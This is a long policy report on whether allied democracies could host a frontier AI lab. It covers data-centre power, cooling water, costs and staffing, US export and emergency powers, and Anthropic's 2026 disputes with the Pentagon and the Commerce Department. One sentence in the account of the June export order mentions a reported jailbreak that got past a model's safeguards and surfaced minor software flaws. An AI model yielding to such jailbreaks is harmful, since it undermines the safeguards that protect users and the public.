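# Could Canada, Europe or Asia's democracies host a frontier AI lab? Power, water, researchers and capital

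## What a country must supply to host a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab is one of the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, names the largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. All five belong to American companies and their closest rivals are Chinese, so users elsewhere buy access to their models. After a US order briefly cut foreigners off from two of the leading models in 2026, other governments began to ask whether a frontier lab could operate in their countries. That depends on whether a country can supply enough electricity, water, researchers and money, and on how soon.

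"Hosting" a lab can mean three different things. Moving a lab means that an existing US company shifts its headquarters, staff and legal home abroad. Growing one means building a domestic company up to the frontier. Housing one means that the lab stays American but some of the data centres it uses are in the host country.

An existing lab that moved to the country would bring the most at once: its taxes, its researchers, its models, and the power to regulate all of them. Growing a domestic lab would bring the same things more slowly, but would also free the country from foreign decisions about who may use which model. The country would still depend, however, on chips from suppliers whose exports Washington can restrict.

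Housing a lab's data centres leaves the company under US law, but *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht's essay on what US allies could offer the labs, argues that it would still be valuable. A country that could take a tenth of the world's inference capacity (the capacity to run finished models) offline could raise prices for everyone, much as oil exporters with single-digit shares of world supply have done. It could also enforce its contracts by shutting down a lab's data centre if the lab stopped supplying its newest model. And it could tax some of the profits at a time when AI may be reducing income tax revenue, although Leicht concedes that the host would first have to offer large tax breaks.

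A host government has real leverage because it can shut down a lab's site, but it would lose the service too, and a lab with most of its capacity in the United States could carry on without that site. Washington may also object to a foreign government having this leverage. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the US think tank Brookings, lists it among the risks of building abroad, along with model theft and drone attacks. The paper also raises the question of which kinds of work should be allowed to leave the United States at all.

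### What a lab does with its computers

Labs train and run their models on accelerators, chips specialised for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. "Compute" usually means the total capacity of these chips. Some of it goes to training, in which many thousands of accelerators adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months. The accelerators constantly exchange results, so labs prefer to keep them close together, connected by very fast cables. Some goes to research experiments, mostly smaller training runs and tests that labs use to decide what goes into the next large training run. The rest goes to inference, which means running trained models for customers.

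Serving customers takes a smaller share of a frontier lab's compute than outsiders tend to assume. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9bn on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving users of its Claude models. The balance may be different for AI as a whole. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency, which holds that energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", and a McKinsey projection that puts inference ahead of training from 2027. It also cites a 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear. Training and inference also overlap, because models now learn partly by attempting tasks and receiving scores, and each attempt is inference done for research.

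Inference for users is the only part of a lab's computing that has much reason to be near them. Brookings calls it latency-sensitive, or sensitive to delay, while training can go almost anywhere. Even for inference, distance often matters little. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a data centre 5,000 kilometres away adds at least 50 milliseconds to a round trip. That might make a voice assistant worse, but somebody waiting ten seconds for an answer, or an hour for a program, would not notice. A country far from the big markets can therefore still bid for most of what a lab does, and a country with many users has only a modest advantage.

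### How large the sites are now

The five largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's tracker are all in the United States. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. It ranks them by IT power, the electricity available to the computers alone, and converts their chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator that the industry uses as a standard for comparison.

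| Site | Owner and user | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These power figures are estimates, and the true value is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about four times in five. They also go out of date in weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a chart dated 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW.

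Leicht describes Rainier, Amazon's project for Anthropic, as a 2.2-gigawatt campus with around a million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI expects Rainier's main site, New Carlisle, to have 1,925 MW of IT power in 2028. Cooling and other overheads bring that to about 2.3 gigawatts, close to Leicht's figure. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site now under construction, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the same year.

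The pace of building matters as much as the size. Epoch AI calculates that the largest site held about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, and that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since. The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because each generation of chips does more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If power kept doubling every ten months, the largest site in mid-2028 would have more than four gigawatts, nearly twice what Microsoft plans for Wisconsin. Unless somebody breaks ground on such a site very soon, the growth of single sites will slow. A one-gigawatt campus that opens in 2029 is unlikely to be among the world's largest.

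No leading lab depends on a single campus. Epoch AI estimates, from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed, that the company's data centres together had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s around the end of 2025. Colossus 2 alone now has nearly that much.

Very little of this capacity is in allied countries. The United States had around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, another US think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The study estimates that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than New Carlisle.

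### A one-gigawatt campus, step by step

A convenient unit for comparing countries is a campus that can draw one gigawatt (1,000 MW) at its peak, counting everything on the site.

Fans, pumps, chillers and wiring losses use some of a data centre's electricity. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by what the computers use, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, and the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW and more. Those are averages over time, but the power connection must be large enough for the worst hot afternoon. For this peak PUE, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at sites run by hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and 1.4 elsewhere. At 1.2, the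 campus has 1,000 ÷ 1.2 = 833 MW for its computers, enough for third place in the table above.

At 833 MW, a lab could run roughly 400,000 accelerators, assuming it uses Nvidia's B200 in the GB200 version, which is rated at about 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that rating by 1.74 to cover each chip's share of ordinary processors, memory, networking and power conversion, which brings the total to about 2.09 kW per chip. Abilene's figures are consistent with this. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it had 100,000 such chips in December 2025, running on a little over 200 MW. In computing power, 400,000 of these chips equal about a million H100s. Other chips can deliver less per megawatt. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own Trainium, gets about a third less computing out of each megawatt than Abilene does.

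A one-gigawatt campus running at full capacity all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. Epoch AI reports that idle time and maintenance hold average consumption to 60–80 percent of capacity. At 70 percent, the campus would use 6.1 TWh a year, an average draw of 700 MW, compared with about 800 MW for the city of San Diego.

For capital cost, Epoch AI uses $38bn per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26bn buys servers and networks and $12bn pays for buildings, land and utility works. For 833 MW that is about $22bn of computers in $10bn of buildings. A campus with poorer cooling costs less in total only because it holds fewer machines:

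| One-gigawatt campus | Peak PUE 1.2 | Peak PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 833 MW | 714 MW |
| Accelerators (GB200) | about 400,000 | about 340,000 |
| Servers and networks | $21.7bn | $18.6bn |
| Buildings, land, utility works | $10.0bn | $8.6bn |
| Total capital | $31.7bn | $27.1bn |
| Electricity per year, at 70% | 6.1 TWh | 6.1 TWh |

These totals are probably low. According to figures that Quartz (2026) collected, OpenAI's Stargate programme had about seven gigawatts of planned capacity for more than $400bn, or about $57bn a gigawatt. An announced programme is less precisely defined than a cost model and may include items that Epoch AI leaves out, such as an on-site power station. Still, a finance ministry would be wise to treat $30bn as the bottom of the range.

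Nearly 70 percent of the money goes on chips and other equipment that costs about the same everywhere and mostly comes from abroad, so cheap land and labour save a host country little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say chips and servers need replacing after three to six years, which means the owner of this campus must spend another $4bn to $7bn in an average year to keep it current. They cite an estimate by New Street Research, an investment firm, that the equipment's yearly loss of value is about seven times the power bill.

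### Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, which the data centre must remove. In the newest data centres, liquid in a sealed loop absorbs heat from the chips and carries it outside. The site's water use depends on how it releases that heat.

With evaporative cooling, the warm liquid passes its heat to water in a cooling tower, where fans blow air through the spray. Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.5 litres. The example campus's computers average 583 MW, so they give off 5.1 billion kilowatt-hours of heat a year. If evaporation removed all of it, the campus would consume about 7.7 billion litres a year, or 21 million litres a day. At 150 litres per person per day, that is the household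 use of 140,000 people.

Consumption here means water that the site does not return. Withdrawal means all the water it takes in. Withdrawal is larger because evaporation leaves salts behind, and the operator has to flush out some water before they build up. If the operator flushes out a quarter of the intake, withdrawal is about 10 billion litres. Most real sites use less water than these figures suggest, because on cool days much of the heat passes directly into the air without evaporating water.

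The alternative is to send the sealed loop through large radiators or chillers, where fans push the heat into the outside air. Such a site fills its loop once and afterwards needs almost no water for cooling. Epoch AI used satellite photographs to identify this equipment at Abilene and at Fairwater in Wisconsin, and to identify cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha. Companies often call the dry version "closed-loop cooling", but the term can mislead because a closed loop around the chips may still pass its heat to an evaporative tower. To judge water use, a planning authority can check whether the heat leaves the site through dry equipment or an evaporative tower.

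Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling because air carries heat less well than evaporating water, so the fans and chillers work harder. If peak PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.3 as a result, the IT power available from a fixed one-gigawatt connection drops from 833 to 769 MW, and the campus can run about 31,000 fewer accelerators, a loss of nearly 8 percent. The penalty is smaller in cold countries and largest in hot, dry ones, where water is scarcest.

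Power stations also use water, and can use more than the campus itself. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so it must get rid of two kilowatt-hours of heat for every kilowatt-hour it sells. If it does so through cooling towers, it evaporates up to three litres of water per kilowatt-hour sold. An efficient gas plant with a steam stage needs perhaps three-quarters of a litre, and wind farms and solar panels need almost none. At those rates, generating the example campus's 6.1 TWh would evaporate up to 18 billion litres at a nuclear plant with towers, or around 4.6 billion at a gas plant. Stations on a coast or a big river often pump water through once and return nearly all of it a little warmer, so they withdraw a huge amount but consume little. A campus that advertises zero water use may therefore have moved its consumption to another river basin, or may truly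 have very little, depending on which power stations supply its grid.

### Getting the power

A country may generate plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to deliver a gigawatt to one site. When a developer requests a connection, the grid operator studies whether existing lines and substations could carry the load on the coldest evening or after a fault. Often they could not, and someone must get permits for new ones and build them. Projects wait in a grid connection queue, which takes years in parts of the United States. Even so, Brookings ranks the country among the fastest in the world for time to power, the wait from a project's announcement or start of construction to its first running chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that time to power influences where companies build more than the price of electricity does.

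Developers therefore look for ways to avoid the queue for a grid connection. The most common is behind-the-meter power, which means generating electricity on the data centre's own site, usually with gas turbines, without sending it through the public grid. US developers do this faster than those in most other major economies, according to Brookings. The arrangement is usually temporary, since Epoch AI observes that almost every such site eventually connects to the grid. Until then, the owner has no grid backup and must buy spare turbines to cover repairs. The site also needs fuel. At 55 percent efficiency, generating 6.1 TWh of electricity a year takes about a billion cubic metres of natural gas, which is easy to obtain in Texas but harder in a country that imports its gas by ship.

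Turbines are scarce because few companies can make them. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries build most of the world's large ones. All three cut back when orders slumped in the late 2010s, and they have been wary of expanding for a boom that might pass. The hottest blades work in gas above the melting point of their metal, and only a few specialist foundries can cast them.

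Transformers are also in short supply, and a site with a grid connection still needs them. They lower the high voltage of a transmission line to a level the site can use. Factories build the big ones to order, wind much of the copper by hand, and need a special grade of silicon steel that few mills produce. Data centres compete for them with new wind and solar farms and with utilities replacing ageing units. A government can speed up its own permitting, but it can do little about manufacturers' backlogs.

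### Staff and money

A frontier lab has a small enough staff that any of the countries in question could provide the office space. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. That total includes sales staff and lawyers, so the number of researchers is smaller.

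Paying the staff is harder. Kabir (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic's staff cost $1.7bn in a single quarter, or about $107,000 per worker per month. That is nearly $1.3m a year each, though much of it is not cash. Personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were $3.15bn, and EconoTimes attributes $1.9bn of the increase over a year earlier to stock and only $510m to cash. A new lab in Toronto or Seoul could also offer shares, but researchers would have to believe they would become valuable.

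Compute costs far more than people do. Anthropic's compute bill for the same half-year was $8.9bn, including $5.6bn in the second quarter, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the third-quarter bill at nearly $10bn, or close to $40bn a year at that rate. R&D World reports that the company's research and development expense for the first half was $9.74bn, more than Merck, Pfizer or Eli Lilly spent on their continuing research.

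Anthropic rents nearly all of this capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and has promised to rent much more. Forlini puts its commitments at $542bn to $567bn, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same filing, puts them at roughly $800bn. The difference seems to arise because Forlini separately lists up to $120.5bn of deals with SpaceX and $125.2bn in rent for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic alone. Adding those to the lower figures gives about $800bn. Against these commitments, the company had $131bn in hand, by Mowshowitz's account, and revenue of $16.8bn in the third quarter, so customers already cover a large part of the cost.

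A lab that a country built from scratch would have no such customers at first, and entry now costs more. You notes that Anthropic spent $433m on compute in all of 2023. It now spends about that much every four days. OpenAI's accounts show how far spending can exceed revenue as a lab grows. In 2025 it took in $13.07bn and spent $34bn, according to figures that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, quoted in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors covered the operating loss of almost $21bn, and close to half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

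## Could a US lab move abroad? Anthropic in 2026

A country that attracted an existing lab would not have to fund those early losses, because the customers would come with the company. Some Europeans took the idea of attracting a lab seriously in 2026, after the US government twice used its powers against Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. The two disputes are the best evidence so far of what the government could do to a lab that tried to leave.

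### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200m contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for autonomous killing or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows a later court opinion.

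The label stops the military from using Claude and defence contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology industry association, describes both rulings. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of the claims, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation and rested on an "empty invocation of national security". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one.

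That statute, a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases, covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile actors. The majority held that motive is irrelevant, so a supplier that openly enforces limits on how its product works can qualify as such a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion.

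The label therefore survives under one statute. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

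### The June order and Austria's letter

The second dispute began on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that the company needed a licence before it exported either model or gave any foreign national access to it. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, because it could not quickly identify which users were foreign. Its older models stayed available.

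The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Lutnick told Anthropic officials feared its models would be used by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not justify the need for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic believed the order was prompted by a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It complied and called the order a misunderstanding. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to withdraw the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026).

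The European Commission responded within two days. A spokesperson told Reuters that it was assessing the practical effects and that such measures should not discriminate against partners (*EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). On 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, went a little further, saying that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and that the episode showed why Europe had to depend less on foreign technology (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

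On 26 June Commerce partly relented with a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 but kept the restriction on Fable 5. Two days later the Austrian government published a letter to Virkkunen from Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*, Pröll complained that a market of 450 million people had lost access to the newest technology overnight. He proposed that the EU explore the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in Europe, and offered legal certainty, market access and capital. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) noted that he expected scepticism and did not explain how this could happen. Anthropic did not immediately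 comment.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model (letter quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The order had lasted 18 days. Pröll's letter probably did not end it, because Commerce had begun to relax the order before he published.

### What a lab would leave behind

Leicht wrote his essay in the week after Hegseth announced the Pentagon designation, when people in Europe were already talking about moving Anthropic there. He thinks a full move would fail on compute and capital.

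A frontier lab, in his account, consists mostly of a very large amount of compute. Anyone moving one would have to replace that compute on the same timetable as its American rivals. Leicht compared the million or so Trainium2 chips that Amazon was installing for Anthropic with about 57,000 accelerators in all the EU's public supercomputers, a ratio of more than 17 to one. Counting chips is a crude measure because they differ in speed. Many of the European accelerators are older and slower than an H100, but even if they all matched one, New Carlisle, the main site in that Amazon project, would have about 14 times their combined computing power. Adding private sites would not close the gap, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Europe's major AI data centres combined below New Carlisle.

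Some of Leicht's numbers are now too small. He described a separate $50bn data-centre deal as a major addition to Anthropic's supply, but the company's commitments have since grown to roughly $800bn. Replacing New Carlisle alone would cost about $39bn, based on Epoch AI's average cost, and take nearly two years at American building speed. Leicht estimates that the EU's planned AI gigafactories would open in 2028 at the earliest.

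I would expect a reader to ask why Anthropic could not move its headquarters and go on renting in Indiana.

Leicht strongly doubts that Washington would let Anthropic move abroad. The government could restrict a foreign company's remote use of American data centres, and officials who had already punished Anthropic over contract terms would probably take further action against it if it tried to leave.

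The argument about capital is weaker. Foreign companies often list in New York, as Spotify did in 2018 and the British chip designer Arm in 2023, but Leicht assumed that a relocated Anthropic would give up an early listing there for a late and poorly funded one in London, while OpenAI reached investors first. Anthropic has since filed for a US listing, so a move now would mean rewriting its prospectus and reassuring investors who had expected an American company. That would be expensive, but the company would lose access to American capital only if the government cut it off. Judging by Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the Pentagon's label has also done less commercial damage than Leicht feared, so the company has less reason to take on the expense of moving.

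Leicht warned governments against making a public offer. He argued that the administration knows Anthropic cannot leave, so an offer gives the company no bargaining power and forces it to refuse publicly to avoid further punishment. Pröll still made a public offer by letter, and Commerce dropped its order two days later, so the letter at least did not provoke immediate retaliation.

### Whether Washington could stop a move

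*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily block a departure without asking Congress. To escape US control, a lab would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

Redwood begins with the chips, which fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules the Commerce Department uses to license exports of civilian goods with military uses. A company that ships its chips to its own building abroad is still exporting them. A frontier lab could not do this secretly, because it would need to move millions of chips, and smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time.

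For money and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), Redwood cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, a president can use this law to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. A lab could hardly relocate without such transactions, and anyone who defied an order blocking them could go to prison.

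The company might then abandon its American assets and start again. Redwood expects Washington to threaten chip makers with the loss of US equipment and software if they supply the company. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States, so the company would struggle even to pay salaries. It could not secretly take its weights either, since the appearance of a very capable model without a large training run would reveal the theft.

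The rule on physical shipments is settled law. Where exports to an ally need no licence, Commerce can require one by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. But the rule matters less for Anthropic than Redwood suggests, because Anthropic rents nearly all its chips from other American companies, which would stay in the US. It matters more whether the government could stop Anthropic from renting those chips from abroad.

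It is unclear whether export law would let the US cut off a lab that moved abroad. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a 30 June analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it, though the June order assumed that it did. An emergency order would be a safer legal basis for cutting off the lab, since presidents have long used the emergency law to forbid Americans from providing services to foreign companies.

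The power over weights is newer still. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule covered weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. One of the June letter's two legal grounds concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and nobody had used it to require licences worldwide. To stop a transfer to Vienna on that ground, Commerce would have to argue that the model was more likely to reach China or Russia from there.

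The emergency law also has a gap here, which Redwood does not discuss. It exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to halt the first Trump administration's measures against TikTok. It is an open question whether model weights count as information in this sense. The exemption does not cover some material already under export control, so the answer may depend on how the Commerce Department classifies the weights. Redwood argues that a recent ruling against Trump's tariffs would not help a lab, because tariffs are taxes while a ban on transactions is a restriction. That seems right, since the law expressly lets a president prohibit transactions.

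Courts would probably give the government considerable leeway. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual grounds for challenging an agency, and the D.C. Circuit wrote of "more deference" on national security in the Pentagon case. Judge Lin's ruling shows that a company can still win if it proves retaliation. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order, claiming it exceeded the government's authority, but once Lutnick withdrew the requirement, there was little left for a judge to block.

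A lab might eventually win in court but be unable to wait for the ruling. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon is unresolved nine months after the designation. At the pace the largest sites are growing, a lab that spent a year in court without its American data centres would fall far behind. Anthropic complied with the June order the same evening, and very few officials have to agree before such an order goes out. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the June decision and that the law didn't require one to.

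The US could pressure chip makers and banks with powers it has used often. It restricted foreign chip makers' sales to the Chinese company Huawei this way, and Redwood notes that it used secondary sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. Nvidia, Amazon and Google are American, so the government could order them not to supply the lab. Allies could retaliate, because they make much of the equipment and memory that American chips depend on, but they would risk a great deal for one company.

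A lab could also move only its legal home, as many American companies have done by shifting theirs to Ireland or Britain to save tax. It would not need to move any chips, but the host country would gain very little. US tax law would still treat the lab as American if its old shareholders owned at least 80 percent of the new parent and it did little of its business in the new country. If European investors bought a large stake instead, a US government committee that screens foreign investment could review the deal, and the president could block it.

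The remaining question is whether the government would want to stop a lab from leaving. Redwood expects a departure to cause an uproar, as if Lockheed Martin had announced a move to Canada, and cites the White House's 2025 AI plan, which called dominance in AI a "national security imperative". The same administration has been fairly relaxed about chip exports, but Redwood argues that those sales earn money for American companies, whereas a departing lab would take its profits away. A future president might be more willing to let a lab move to an ally, but a company planning a move that takes years cannot count on that.

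### Whether the staff could leave

Redwood accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money. American citizens don't need government permission to take a job in Toronto or Paris, and the emergency law exempts ordinary travel. They could not take weights, code or trade secrets. General skill in training models is not controlled, but explaining controlled technology to foreign colleagues can count as an export.

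Redwood doubts that researchers' knowledge alone would be enough to compete. Anthropic's history suggests that it sometimes is, since a group that left OpenAI founded the company in 2021 and brought it to the frontier within a few years. But they had the backing of American investors and cloud companies, and training a leading model cost far less then. A group that emigrated now would in effect be starting a new lab, or joining an existing one such as Canada's Cohere, and would need tens of billions of dollars to catch up. It is unclear whether many researchers want to leave, but the June order gave the foreign ones a reason to consider it, because it shut them out of their own employer's best models for two weeks.

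### Offices and data centres abroad

A lab can move part of its work abroad without trying to escape US law. Anthropic already has offices in London, Dublin, Zürich and Tokyo, and a host government could try to turn one of them into a major research centre. But an order like the one in June would stop British or Swiss staff there from working on the newest models, and the company would need a licence to send a copy of those models even to American staff at the office.

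Data centres abroad have the same weakness. The June order also covered copies of models outside the United States, according to Cyber Security News, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to move a model between foreign countries or transfer it within one. A host country can switch off the machines in its territory, but it cannot make an American company load a newer model onto them if the US government forbids it.

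Leicht proposes a gradual plan that accepts this limit. He wants allied democracies to host a sizeable minority of the American labs' compute and business, and would be as happy with OpenAI or Google DeepMind as with Anthropic. Canada and a broad group of European countries, ideally including Britain, would start by asking the labs what conditions they need. Governments could sign contracts for the models straight away, including for the kind of security work the Pentagon had just taken from Anthropic. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and established industrial companies could invest. Countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain could give friendly labs better access to equipment for making custom chips.

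Leicht wants governments to allow on-site gas turbines and small nuclear reactors at the data centres, grant building permits quickly, and leave the construction to the companies. He also wants exemptions from copyright and data-protection law, so that labs can train models abroad at least as freely as in America. Otherwise a lab might open large offices abroad but keep its most valuable work at home. Since only some members of the group would get the data centres and the tax revenue, he suggests that the members share the costs and the proceeds.

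Moving to Europe would appeal to a lab partly as protection from disputes like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. Such a dispute could not take the same form there, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. But European regulators have powers of their own. On 4 December Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations over incidents they had disclosed in the summer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Cyprus News Agency in *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026).

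The plan is politically awkward because Leicht wants it to give allies leverage over American companies, but also wants Washington to regard it as buying American and to keep the right to limit which technology leaves. Any US official who reads the essay will notice both aims. Redwood expects a backlash even against a gradual shift of staff and data centres, although it is considering companies that want to leave, while those in Leicht's plan would remain American.

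### The security objections

Brookings's August paper sets out the reasons an American official might give for refusing. Foreign intelligence services or insiders could steal weights or chips, sabotage the site, or gain hidden access and manipulate the models. A theft could speed up China's progress as well as cost the company money. The United States faces these dangers at home too, but abroad it has less control over who guards the building.

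Two of the objections apply even to close allies. Host governments have their own laws that can compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and those laws do not always suit American interests. A host could also use its sites as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, as Leicht hopes it will. Brookings compares the danger, with reservations, to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. If training sites became concentrated abroad, the United States might feel obliged to defend them.

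Physical attack is a much greater risk in some places than in others. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East. The strikes cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, and the water did further damage. Brookings warns that air defences and reinforced buildings are expensive and may not withstand a sustained attack by a swarm of cheap drones. Yet President Trump had already announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. An administration that accepts that risk in the Gulf would find it hard to reject Canada or Spain as physically unsafe.

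Growing opposition at home may also make American companies more interested in building abroad. Brookings reports that some US counties have already halted new data centres, that several states are considering the same, and that some governors want to tax the electricity such sites use. Its project has funding from Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Google, which builds data centres, but the paper does not argue for allowing them abroad. It describes model development, including inference for research, as especially sensitive. On that reasoning, Washington should find it easier to approve a site that serves customers than one that trains the next model, although serving customers also requires a copy of the weights on site.

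## Canada

Canada is on course to house part of a frontier lab's computing. On 8 July 2026 Meta, which owns one of the five largest labs, broke ground on a one-gigawatt data-centre campus near Edmonton, Alberta. CTV News reports that it will be Meta's largest data centre outside the United States and that, by comparison, the whole city of Edmonton needs about 1.4 gigawatts of power.

Many other companies want to build data centres in Canada. Planned projects could raise the country's capacity to 20 gigawatts, according to a government document reported by The Canadian Press (2026, *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects*). Most of these projects will probably never get a grid connection, because the provinces control electricity and several have begun to ration it.

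### Hydropower in Quebec and British Columbia

Quebec has large dams, low electricity prices, a cold climate and a state-owned utility, Hydro-Québec. According to *Data centre regulation in Québec* (2026), by the law firm BLG, the province began courting data centres in 2016 but changed course as electricity became scarce. Since 2023, data centres seeking 5 MW or more have needed a minister's approval. Officials compare applications instead of taking them in order, and favour projects with the most benefit per megawatt. A frontier campus would struggle on that measure because it would create few permanent jobs for the power it uses. Meta expects to employ about 300 people permanently at its Alberta site, roughly one for every three megawatts.

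Hydro-Québec (2026) counted 80 data centres in the province in April. Together they draw only about 200 MW at their peak. The utility said this could reach about 1,000 MW by 2035 (*A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains*, 2026). A single one-gigawatt campus would use more than that entire increase of about 800 MW.

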